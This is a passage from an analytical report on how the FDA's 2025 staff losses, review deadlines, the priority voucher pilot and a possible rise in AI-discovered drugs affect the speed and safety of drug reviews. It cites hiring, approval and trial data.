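Reliance also adds little capacity for first reviews unless agencies divide them up. Suppose ten agencies each review the same 100 drugs. With full reliance, one agency does 100 full reviews and the other nine do 900 short ones between them, which frees staff only at those nine. They could take on first reviews of other drugs, but companies choose where to file first, usually the FDA because the American market is the most profitable. A slowdown at the FDA would then delay every agency waiting for its assessment, and a mistake there could spread to all of them.

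## The loss of FDA staff since 2025

In fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, the FDA lost nearly a fifth of the staff in the two centres that review medicines. Companies filed 157 original marketing applications that year, up from 129 the year before. The cuts were an unplanned test of what happens when review capacity falls, but their effect is hard to isolate because the FDA also changed leaders, started a fast-review pilot and gave its staff AI tools within a few months. Drug reviews stayed close to schedule through 2025, with some signs of delay in the second half.

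### How many people left

According to the FDA's *CDER & CBER Net Hiring Data*, the drugs centre ended the fiscal year with 1,093 fewer employees than it started with, a fall of 18%. The biologics centre, which handles vaccines, blood products and gene therapies, had 224 fewer, a fall of 16%. BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA* wrongly gives these full-year losses as losses for the last quarter alone, when the net losses were 740 and 190.

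| Employees | Drugs centre | Biologics centre |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 5,482 | 1,236 |
| October 2024 | 6,044 | 1,373 |
| End of June 2025 | 5,691 | 1,339 |
| End of September 2025 | 4,951 | 1,149 |
| End of December 2025 | 4,888 | 1,122 |

Hiring almost stopped as well. The drugs centre hired 24 people between January and September 2025, compared with 546 in the whole of fiscal year 2024. About a third of its shift from growing to shrinking came from reduced hiring, and the rest came from increased departures.

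The table probably dates many of the losses too late. In April 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 10,000 positions, around 3,500 of them at the FDA. Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted in *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025), explained that the departures recorded in the last quarter included people who had retired, been laid off or gone on administrative leave earlier in the year but had remained on the payroll. He calculated that the remaining staff would need to be 20% more productive to do the same work, and thought this would take several years, if it was possible at all.

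### Who left

According to the law firm Venable, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the layoffs had not affected scientific reviewers or inspectors, and that the agency had "consolidated" offices such as human resources, information technology and procurement. Those who lost their jobs included policy and communications staff and people who arranged meetings with companies or booked inspectors' travel. Several senior managers also left, including Peter Marks, who ran the biologics centre, and Peter Stein, who ran the office that houses the drug review divisions.

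Reviewers could still resign or retire. BioSpace's *CDER Employees Leave FDA in Droves Amid HHS Overhaul* counted 385 departures from the drugs centre in the first half of 2025, about three times as many as a year earlier. The FDA later acknowledged a "loss of some review capacity".

The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 includes a table of the staff time each office spent on work covered by the drug fee act. The table gives this time in full-time posts and combines those paid for by fees with those paid for by taxpayers.

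| Office | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Drugs (medical reviewers) | 1,334 | 1,313 | −2% |
| Translational Sciences (statisticians, clinical pharmacologists) | 581 | 597 | +3% |
| Pharmaceutical Quality (chemists, manufacturing experts) | 460 | 443 | −4% |
| Executive Programs (advisory committees, staff training) | 65 | 52 | −21% |
| Pharmaceutical Quality Operations (factory inspections) | 155 | 128 | −18% |

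These figures are based on hours worked, so they mostly don't reflect departures late in the year. They support Makary's claim about reviewers, at least for 2025, but not his claim about inspectors, unless inspectors moved to work outside the fee act.

Losing 18% of its reviewers at random would have immediately cut the FDA's capacity to review applications by about 18%. Losing managers and support staff does less immediate damage, because a statistician can still analyse a trial after the person who schedules meetings has left. But reviewers then have to do some of the scheduling themselves, and fewer experienced people remain to settle disagreements, handle unusual cases and train recruits. Fewer inspections could also delay approvals, since factory problems are a common reason for complete response letters.

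### Reviews stayed mostly on time

The FDA approved 53 novel drugs and biologics in 2025, somewhat fewer than in 2023 or 2024. Only two of the 53 took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, a summary by the consultancy The FDA Group of an Endpoints News analysis. In both cases, the agency had extended the review to assess new data. More than 20 of the 53 took eight months or less.

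By its own count, the FDA was meeting eight of its ten review goals for applications received in fiscal year 2025. It blamed staff losses for the two misses, but they are weak evidence because each resulted from a single late decision, out of seven for one goal and six for the other. The eight successes are almost as weak as evidence. By the end of September, the FDA had decided only four of the 30 standard applications for new active ingredients and biologics it had received that year, and most of the others weren't due yet.

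Figures from later in 2025 are less reassuring. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets found that 78% of approvals in the second half of the year came on time, compared with a usual 85 to 90%. Its analysts attributed the drop to short-staffing. RBC counted approvals of new uses for existing drugs but not refusals, so its figures are not directly comparable with the FDA's. The period also included a 43-day government shutdown, which may have delayed some decisions.

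The evidence for 2026 is thinner. The FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report* shows 34 approvals from October to December 2025 and 25 from January to March 2026. A drop of that size could easily be chance. Companies filed 90 applications in those six months, a pace that would bring the year's total to 180, the highest in more than a decade. Device reviews slowed in the first half of 2026, but a different FDA centre handles most of those. The FDA's annual report for fiscal year 2026 will be the first to cover a full year of drug reviews at the lower staffing level.

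### Advice to companies

Many people expected the staff losses to harm the FDA's meetings with companies first. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that drug developers now find the agency harder to deal with. The official figures only partly support this. The table shows the share of requests that the FDA handled on time, by the fiscal year in which it received them. The 2025 figures are provisional.

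| Task | Time limit | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a milestone meeting, such as one before an IND | 60 days | 80% | 83% |
| Schedule a meeting at the end of a trial phase | 70 days | 83% | 91% |
| Schedule an early meeting about a novel product | 75 days | 97% | 84% |
| Send written advice in place of a milestone meeting | 60 days | 89% | 85% |
| Send written advice in place of most other meetings | 75 days | 90% | 88% |
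| Reply to a company's answer to a clinical hold | 30 days | 91% | 89% |

Most scheduling improved, but written advice became slightly slower. The FDA scheduled 905 milestone meetings, up from 829, and handled fewer requests in writing, so it was not replacing meetings with written responses to save time, as an overstretched agency might.

These figures measure punctuality, so they can't show whether the advice got worse. A company that gets a vague answer about its Phase 3 trial design may not discover the problem until it receives a complete response letter several years later. Developers' complaints are therefore worth taking seriously, even though there is no good way yet to check them against results.

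### Why reviews held up

The simplest explanation is that the effects take time to appear. Most of the recorded losses came in the last three months of the fiscal year, so the drugs centre's average headcount was only about 2% lower than the year before. The time its staff spent on fee-act work fell by about 1%. Many of the drugs approved in 2025 had also gone through most of their review before most of the departures. RBC's figures for the second half of the year fit this explanation.

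The FDA may also have kept up its review of marketing applications at the expense of other work. Reviewing those applications takes a small share of its staff time, which would make this easier. An application for a new active ingredient or a biologic needs an average of 7,849 hours of staff time, and other new drug applications need 2,922. At those rates, the 157 applications filed in fiscal year 2025 would need about 400 full-time staff, while the two centres had the equivalent of about 4,600 people on fee-act work. The rest of that time goes to INDs, meetings, manufacturing changes, safety monitoring and administration, and managers could move staff time from any of these to meet a goal date.

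There are some signs that the FDA diverted staff time from other work to protect reviews. In the biologics centre, staff time on fee-act work rose by about 10% in 2025, although average headcount rose by only 3%. The FDA also missed some less urgent deadlines, publishing its five-year financial plan four months late and missing its dates for a manufacturing strategy and for draft guidance on innovative trial designs. But if it had cut heavily into all its other work to protect reviews, its meeting performance should have worsened more than it did. IND reviews could have suffered without anyone outside the agency noticing, because the fee agreement sets no goal for them.

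A third possible reason is that user fees pay for most drug review, so laying off reviewers would have saved taxpayers little. But the FDA was still subject to the government's hiring freeze and could not advertise vacated jobs to outsiders, although it had money to replace some of the people who left. It collected $1.46 billion in fees, spent $1.36 billion and carried $414 million forward.

Reviews probably stayed on time in fiscal year 2025 mostly because the staff losses take time to affect them. That delay will explain less as time passes, so if reviews turn out to have stayed on time through 2026 too, that would be much better evidence that the FDA had spare capacity or could shift staff between tasks.

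### Rebuilding

The fee agreement that began in fiscal year 2023 committed the FDA to hiring 352 more people over five years. The FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates* show that hiring was slow even before the cuts. Of the 210 posts planned for the first year, the agency had filled 151 by the end of that year and 201 by December 2025, more than two years later. In fiscal year 2025 it filled 17 of 44, all before April. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 it filled none of 15.

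Hiring picked up in early 2026, but the drugs centre still lost more people than it gained between January and March, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*. The FDA had a reported 2,200 open jobs in July and more than 1,000 by November. The drop doesn't mean the agency filled all those jobs, since it can also withdraw posts. A lawyer quoted by Bilodeau thought the shortages were unlikely to end soon.

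Recruiting is also harder for an agency whose direction keeps changing. The drugs centre had five heads during 2025, including acting ones. Makary resigned as commissioner in 2026, and President Trump nominated Heidi Overton in August but withdrew the nomination in November. Sara Brenner then returned as acting commissioner, and Jeffrey Vacirca is to join as deputy commissioner for drugs, according to RAPS's *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner*. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent chief for the rest of Trump's term. In October, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* noted reports that some staff feared a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs.

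Drug companies can usually pay experienced reviewers more than the FDA can, although Congress has let the agency exceed normal federal salaries for some scientific posts. Training recruits also takes time from the senior reviewers whom the FDA can least spare.

At the end of 2025, the two centres had about 1,470 fewer people than a year earlier. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, when the FDA had money for new posts and no hiring freeze, they together grew by about 350 people a year. At that rate, returning to the old headcount would take a little over four years, and replacing the lost experience would take longer.

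### What the 2027 fee renewal could fund

The FDA cannot collect drug fees after September 2027 unless Congress passes a new law, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. If Congress failed to do so, a reserve the size of the one in 2025 would cover less than four months of current fee-funded spending. The threat of losing reviewers whose salaries the fees pay gives Congress a strong reason to act on time, so a long lapse is unlikely.

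Renewal would mostly pay for existing staff. American Action Forum described the package that emerged from the negotiations in May 2026 as "more evolutionary than revolutionary". But a larger increase would not have to cost much. The FDA puts the average cost of a full-time employee in drug review at $236,465, so an extra $100 million a year, about 7% of the fees collected in 2025, would pay for about 420 people. Based on the hours above, they could review as many marketing applications as companies filed in 2025.

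If only marketing applications doubled, the FDA would need about 400 more reviewers, slightly more than the two centres have recently added in a year. The agency could start sooner by moving staff from other work. If all the work covered by the fee act doubled, including INDs and meetings, it would need about 4,600. The two centres grew by about 5% a year in 2023 and 2024, and the FDA's drug-review staff grew by nearly 6% a year between 1992 and 2004. At those rates, doubling the staff would take 12 to 14 years. China expanded its reviewing staff much faster, but from a very small base.

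An increase in AI-originated candidates would at first be closer to the second case, because INDs and requests for advice would grow before marketing applications did. The FDA would then be less able to meet its review deadlines by moving staff away from INDs and advice.

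## Whether faster reviews let more harmful products through

A regulator can speed up by adding reviewers or by giving the same reviewers less time, and the risks to patients differ. If the agency doubles the team and halves the time, each application still gets the same number of staff hours, but halving the time with the same team forces reviewers to leave out about half of the work.

Adding staff to speed up reviews can also carry a risk, because some dangers appear only with time. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad traced an outbreak of severe birth defects to the drug. A larger team could have read the application faster, but doctors would not have discovered the birth defects any sooner.

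The 1992 fee act introduced extra staff and deadlines together, so their effects on safety are very hard to separate. The best available approach is to compare drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times under the same law. Both groups benefited from the extra staff, so a difference in safety is more likely to come from the deadline.

### Approvals just before the deadline

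Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first such comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety withdrawals and more new black-box warnings, the FDA's most serious label warnings. Their makers were also more likely to discontinue a dosage form, such as one strength of tablet. FDA officials replied in the journal that the data contained errors, and that the safety differences were not statistically significant after they corrected those errors. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reanalysed the data and stood by their main conclusion.

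In 2012, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with a longer record in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first checked whether deadlines had changed when drugs were approved, using 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the fee acts, the approval rate for priority drugs still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, approvals had been unusually unlikely in the sixth month. These estimates control for the number of staff in the FDA's drugs centre, so hiring doesn't explain the concentration of approvals around the deadline.

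They then followed 337 drugs approved under the fee acts. The table gives the odds of each problem for drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines, divided by the odds for drugs approved at other times, so a value of 1 would mean no difference. The 2008 figures are those first published, before the FDA objected. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the 2012 paper.

| Later problem | 2008 paper | 2012 paper | 95% range, 2012 paper |
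|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Dosage form discontinued | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Among 247 drugs approved since 1996, safety alerts were also about 70% more frequent for the pre-deadline drugs. The result for discontinued dosage forms is no longer statistically significant. Discontinuation was the weakest measure of safety, since companies also drop products that sell badly.

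The range for withdrawals is very wide. If 2 in every 100 drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, the central estimate for drugs approved just before a deadline would be about 12 in 100, but anything from 3 to 39 in 100 would fit the data. An effect at the bottom of that range would matter much less in deciding how quickly to review drugs.

Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the company's record of approvals, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, and the year. They also matched similar drugs in two ways, tried windows other than two months, and compared the pre-deadline approvals with approvals from the same stage of review before 1992. The results varied, but the pre-deadline drugs were not significantly safer in any of these checks.

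The drugs approved near the deadline may still have been different to begin with. Reviewers may approve an obviously good drug early and use all the available time on a doubtful one. In that case, approval near the deadline would be a sign of a doubtful drug, and another three months of review might not have prevented the harm. Matching can't correct for doubts that don't appear in the data. The comparison with the years before 1992 helps only a little, because there was no effective deadline then to make approvals of doubtful drugs bunch in those months.

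Some evidence suggests how deadlines could cause harm. In the survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General, many reviewers felt short of time, and FDA staff described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". A label that leaves out an important warning can make an otherwise acceptable drug dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. Of these drugs, those approved just before the deadline seemed even less likely to do so, but that difference was significant in only one of two models.

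If rushed labels were the problem, the 2012 change to the review process should have reduced it by adding two months and moving some discussions earlier, but the data end before that change. Most approved drugs now pass at the first attempt, often close to the goal date. Approval just before the deadline is therefore normal, and the old odds ratios may no longer apply to it.

The 2012 paper also links each safety withdrawal to 29,741 additional reports of reactions associated with a death, but describes this result as only suggestive. The figure can't be a count of separate patients. Thomas Moore and colleagues counted about 15,000 reported deaths for all drugs in 2005, so ten withdrawals at 29,741 deaths each would exceed all the deaths reported in the eleven years the paper covers.

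### Withdrawals and warnings before and after 1992

Other studies have compared the safety of drugs as a whole before and after the fee acts. In a 2005 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Berndt and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of safety withdrawals. GAO had reported in 2002 that 3.1% of new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 had been withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000.

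Other measures look worse for faster reviews. In a 2008 paper in the *Journal of Health Economics*, Mary Olson found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. In a 2014 paper in *Health Affairs*, Cassie Frank and colleagues followed 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009 for up to 16 years on the market. Of every 100 drugs approved after the first fee act, 26.7 received a new black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 21.2 for drugs approved before it.

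These findings can be reconciled because withdrawals are so rare that a few cases can change the result. GAO's 3.5% rate came from nine withdrawals among 259 drugs, with two among the 128 approved in 1993–1996 and seven among the 131 approved in 1997–2000. Someone who looked only at the second period would have found a rate of 5.3% and might have concluded that the fee acts had done serious harm. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 750 drugs in each period to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that faster reviews are safe, although it does make a very large increase in withdrawals unlikely.

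Warnings are more common and so easier to study, but their number depends on how hard people look for problems. Moore and colleagues found that reports of serious drug reactions rose from about 35,000 in 1998 to 90,000 in 2005. With more reports, the FDA can find a problem in a drug that is no more dangerous than its predecessors. The FDA's willingness to act can also change. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to require studies and change labels. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a review of 560 drugs that found the 2007 law did not significantly change the overall time to a drug's first safety action, though some actions came earlier. So the new powers may have contributed less to the rise in warnings than one would expect.

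More of the later drugs also treated cancer, AIDS and other serious diseases, for which patients and doctors accept harsher side effects. The FDA reviews such drugs faster, so in a study that didn't fully adjust for these differences, harm that came from the type of drug would appear to come from faster review. Olson's result may have this problem.

The studies suggest that the faster reviews after 1992 probably did slight harm, most likely because of deadline pressure. They don't show that faster reviews are less safe when an agency has enough staff. Even if the withdrawal rate stayed constant, more approvals would mean more harmful drugs on sale. At a rate of 3.5%, about two of the 53 novel products approved in 2025 would eventually be withdrawn. With ten times as many approvals, it would be about 18 a year, and the FDA would have to find them among many more products.

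### Harm from waiting

A slow review can also kill people. The usual way to count these deaths is to multiply the number a drug prevents in a year by the length of the delay. If a heart drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, six months of avoidable review time leads to about 500 deaths. The calculation requires an estimate of how well the drug works in ordinary patients and a judgment about which part of the delay was avoidable. People also usually apply it only to drugs that turned out well. A fair count would include the patients whom a slower review protected, as with thalidomide.

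Investigators can often name the patients a bad drug injured, but nobody can identify the people who would have survived if a good drug had arrived earlier. FDA officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026) argues that the agency is too rigid, citing companies the FDA turned down for using historical data, running trials in a single region or having minor manufacturing faults. The Alliance campaigns for less regulation, and its five case studies can't establish how often the FDA is wrong. Most of its complaints are also about the standard of evidence, which more reviewers would not change.

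Philipson and colleagues estimated that the fee acts saved more life-years than were lost to drugs later withdrawn. Their estimate of the harm leaves out drugs that stayed on the market but received a late warning, so the comparison somewhat overstates the net benefit of faster reviews. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

The best balance also depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. The usual statistical standard for a trial allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. They calculated that the best limit is about 24% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and about 1% for prostate cancer, which usually doesn't. By similar reasoning, a hurried review is easier to justify for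 a fatal disease with no treatment than for a condition that patients can live with for decades.

### The national priority vouchers

The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which offered FDA decisions in one to two months, was a recent trial of much faster review. Makary announced the program in June 2025. The FDA named nine recipients that October and had raised the total to 15 by November. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), 22 drugs eventually received a voucher, and the FDA had approved 12 of them by November 2026. Several approvals came at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have.

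The target of one to two months excludes some of the work. FDA's *FAQs Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* gives companies about 60 days to send material before they formally apply, followed by a short check that the application is complete. The target period starts only after that check, so the full process would take more than three months, which is still very fast.

FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* says that companies could also use vouchers for new uses of existing drugs and for manufacturing changes. The programme's first approval, in December 2025, was meant to strengthen domestic production of an antibiotic. The fourth was for a higher dose of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug that millions of people had already taken. The fifth, in April 2026, was the first for a drug with a new active ingredient. Reviewing a new dose of a familiar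 drug in two months is a much weaker test of whether fast reviews are safe than reviewing a new drug that quickly.

Under the FDA's rules, the ordinary review team made its own recommendation and then discussed it with a council of senior officials. The centre responsible for the product kept the final decision, and the legal standard for approval did not change. Reviewers seem to have been able to resist the timetable. The Pharma Letter's *Reported delays to FDA reviews under new fast-track program* (January 2026) said that up to four decisions were late. Reviewers had postponed a decision on a drug for a rare blood disorder by two weeks because of concerns about its trial data and potential for abuse. The decision on the diabetes drug Tzield was more than a month late after reports of side effects that included one death.

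Peter Stein, one of the senior managers who left the FDA in 2025, objected to the pace, calling the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" in remarks quoted by RAPS's conference report *DIA*. Many other objections concerned the choice of products. FDA (2025) quotes Makary as saying that vouchers went to companies that had agreed to make products more affordable or move manufacturing to the United States, or that addressed an unmet health need. Lowering a drug's price or making it in the United States doesn't make its trial data quicker to check. In April 2026, days after President Trump signed an executive order on psychedelic drugs, the FDA gave vouchers to three companies developing psychedelic and related treatments, none of which it has approved.

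American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* summarises doubts about the programme's legal basis and warnings that it could become a "lucrative gift" to favoured companies. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that Congressman Jake Auchincloss called the programme "shrouded in secrecy" and said the FDA had not answered several inquiries from Congress. Critics repeated some of these concerns at a public hearing in June 2026, where companies also suggested improvements.

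Makary, the programme's sponsor, had left in May, and the FDA awarded no new vouchers after that. On November 12 Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the pilot. According to McGovern's summary of the report, the FDA was still accepting applications but not acting on them, and its career scientists again controlled the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. The two most recent voucher drugs to win approval had not gone before the council. The health department denies that the pilot has ended and says that the FDA is using feedback from the hearing to refine it.

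It is too early to say whether the 12 approved products are as safe as others. When Karen Lasser and colleagues studied older drugs in 2002, half of the withdrawals had come within two years of approval, but it took seven years for half of the black-box warnings to appear. Twelve products are also too few to reveal anything but a very large safety problem. The pilot shows that the FDA can decide a few applications very quickly, though Woodcock's objection about the harm to all other applications still applies.

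### Studies that companies still owe

Regulators can approve drugs sooner by leaving some questions for later. The FDA can require a company to study a known serious risk after approval. It can also grant accelerated approval based on an early sign, such as tumour shrinkage, and require a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug helps patients. These later studies matter more when the original evidence is thin. KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the FDA approved more than two thirds of 2024's new drugs based on a single study.

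Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes the FDA's 2021 approval of Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. Some of the agency's own experts opposed approval, and the company had supplied only "limited safety data". The FDA required a further safety study of 300 patients to examine side effects including liver damage, but by autumn 2025 the company had enrolled only 21. Meanwhile the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the approval.

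In FDA data, Hilzenrath found hundreds of follow-up studies behind schedule. The agency's report for fiscal year 2024 presents a similar number more favourably. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements, or 70%, were on schedule, which leaves 489 that weren't. The 70% is hard to interpret because it includes new studies that have not had time to fall behind and excludes all the finished ones. Following the studies required in a single year is more informative. Of the 316 that the FDA required in fiscal year 2018, companies had completed 35% by 2024, and another 24% were delayed.

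Follow-up looks better when researchers count finished trials. RAPS's *Study*, a summary of a July 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, reports that companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials by the end of 2023. That count includes any trials that finished years late, so delays could still have been widespread. In an older dispute, researchers calculated that 20% of the studies set in 2009 and 2010 had not begun after five or six years. According to RAPS's *FDA Disputes Article*, the FDA replied that the researchers had mixed required studies with voluntary ones and ignored justifiable delays.

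Confirmatory trials are especially prone to delay. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) found that 50 of the outstanding trials, or 42%, had started more than a year after approval or not started. Four had not begun after more than ten years. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and the company has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales. Since the end of 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, but *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found that overdue trials were still common in January 2026. From about 330 to more than 33,000 patients were eligible for each cancer drug with an overdue trial.

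Follow-up also uses review capacity, because FDA staff have to agree on each study's design, track its progress and read the results. The FDA has set an average of 299 new study requirements a year since fiscal year 2018. If AI led to ten times as many approvals, with a similar number of requirements per approval, the agency would add about 3,000 a year, and companies would need to find patients for all of them.

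## How much AI-generated work is reaching regulators, and where it waits

By November 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug, and it was reviewing only one marketing application for a drug that some trackers count as AI-discovered. Companies were testing 100 to 200 others in people, mostly in Phase 1 or Phase 2. Regulators see much more AI in medical devices and in the analyses that companies submit to support ordinary drugs.

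An AI-originated drug gives the agency an extra application to review. Using AI to choose the dose of an ordinary drug doesn't add an application, but reviewers have to check the model as well as the usual data.

### AI-originated drugs in trials

Nobody keeps an official count of AI-discovered drugs. Neither FDA approval records nor the American trial registry shows whether a company used AI to discover a drug, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI. Each tracker therefore uses its own definition of an AI-discovered drug.

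Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI. They found 75 products that had entered trials since 2015, and 67 of them were still in trials in 2023. The products included AI-designed molecules and vaccines, drugs aimed at a target AI had found, and existing drugs AI had matched to a new disease. IntuitionLabs quotes a newer count of 117 "AI-enabled" products from 63 companies, as of December 2025. Its source appears to be a conference abstract by Haque and Sai-Palm, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*. Sixty of the 117 had finished Phase 1 and eight had finished Phase 2.

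The number of AI-designed programmes probably rose roughly twofold between 2023 and early 2026, when Medspark, a trade publication, put it at more than 173. Medspark's figure of about two dozen for late 2023 would imply a sevenfold rise, which is hard to believe because Jayatunga and colleagues had already found 67 in trials that year.

At least two AI-originated drugs have reached Phase 3. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and AI both found its target and designed the molecule. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 mL of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20 mL. Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026) that the Phase 3 trial had begun on September 9. The trial will treat about 320 patients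 for a year, and its lead investigator expects the drug to be approved in three to four years if things go well.

The company says it took less than 30 months to get from finding the target to Phase 1, which began around the start of 2022. If approval comes in 2029 or 2030, trials and review will have taken about eight years, which is no faster than usual.

The other is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI. It entered Phase 3 in December 2025, in two trials that will enrol about 1,600 patients.

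The one marketing application is for zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill. The FDA has given it priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists it as the AI drug closest to approval but notes that people dispute the AI label, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

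Investment is a poor guide to how soon more AI-generated work will reach regulators. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not named a drug for human testing by the end of July. It had already delayed its target for starting trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. In the count of 117 products, the median company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase 1 trial.

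### Total applications, devices and AI in the data

The FDA's total workload shows no AI surge yet. Original marketing applications were on course for a ten-year high in fiscal year 2026, but one disputed AI drug can't explain that rise. Even if all 173 AI programmes in the largest count had an IND, they would make up less than 2% of the drugs centre's active commercial INDs. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that the data company Citeline counted slightly fewer drugs in development overall in 2026, though Citeline had changed its counting method and thinks the true number has been roughly flat for several years.

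Devices are further along. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,250 entries in July 2025, and the agency has recently added more than 200 a year, equal to about 7% of the roughly 3,000 510(k)s it clears annually. About three quarters of the listed devices are for radiology, so the work falls heavily on one group of reviewers. The list covers products that contain AI, such as software that checks brain scans for strokes, and doesn't show how many devices companies designed with AI.

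The number of drug submissions that use AI has also grown quickly. Qi Liu and colleagues at the FDA counted 14 submissions with an AI or machine-learning component in 2020 and 132 in 2021, and the FDA later reported more than 500 from 2016 to 2023. In June 2026, according to RAPS, FDA officials described a growing number of submissions that combine AI with real-world evidence, meaning data from ordinary medical care. Reviewers have to ask where the data for such a model came from and how well the model predicts, which takes time even when the number of applications stays the same.

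### Success rates so far

The frequent claim that AI-discovered drugs succeed in 80 to 90% of Phase 1 trials comes from Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that the figure is based on 21 successes in 24 trials, and that 4 of 10 Phase 2 trials succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 97% in Phase 1 and from 12% to 74% in Phase 2.

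BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* describes an analysis by the financial data firm PitchBook with the same two success rates, also based on only ten completed trials. PitchBook probably used the same data, so its analysis shouldn't count as a second finding. PitchBook treats 40% in Phase 2 as an advantage over an industry average of 29%, whereas Jayatunga and colleagues considered 40% about average. Ten trials are too few to determine which is right.

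Newer data show a smaller gain. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled drugs at small companies over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies without AI. Phase 2 results were the same in both groups. The sample was again small, though the IQVIA Institute checked that each programme used AI.

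AI would plausibly help more in Phase 1 than in Phase 2, because a better-designed molecule can be easier for the body to tolerate and process. A well-designed molecule can still fail in Phase 2 because it has the wrong target. BenevolentAI's eczema drug was safe in a trial of 91 adults but did not reduce itching or inflammation.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, part of the Phase 1 advantage comes from choosing easier projects, and the advantage could shrink as companies use AI on harder ones.

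### What a tripling of Phase 1 entries would bring

About 7.9% of drugs entering Phase 1 have won approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. This matches BIO's study of trials from 2011 to 2020, in which 52% of drugs passed Phase 1, 29% passed Phase 2, 58% passed Phase 3 and regulators approved 91% of the applications. At those rates, about 670 drugs would have to enter Phase 1 each year to produce 53 approvals, the number of novel products the FDA approved in 2025.

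The table uses three times that number. In the last column, the additional drugs pass Phase 1 at the 87.5% rate that Jayatunga and colleagues found, and pass later stages at average rates.

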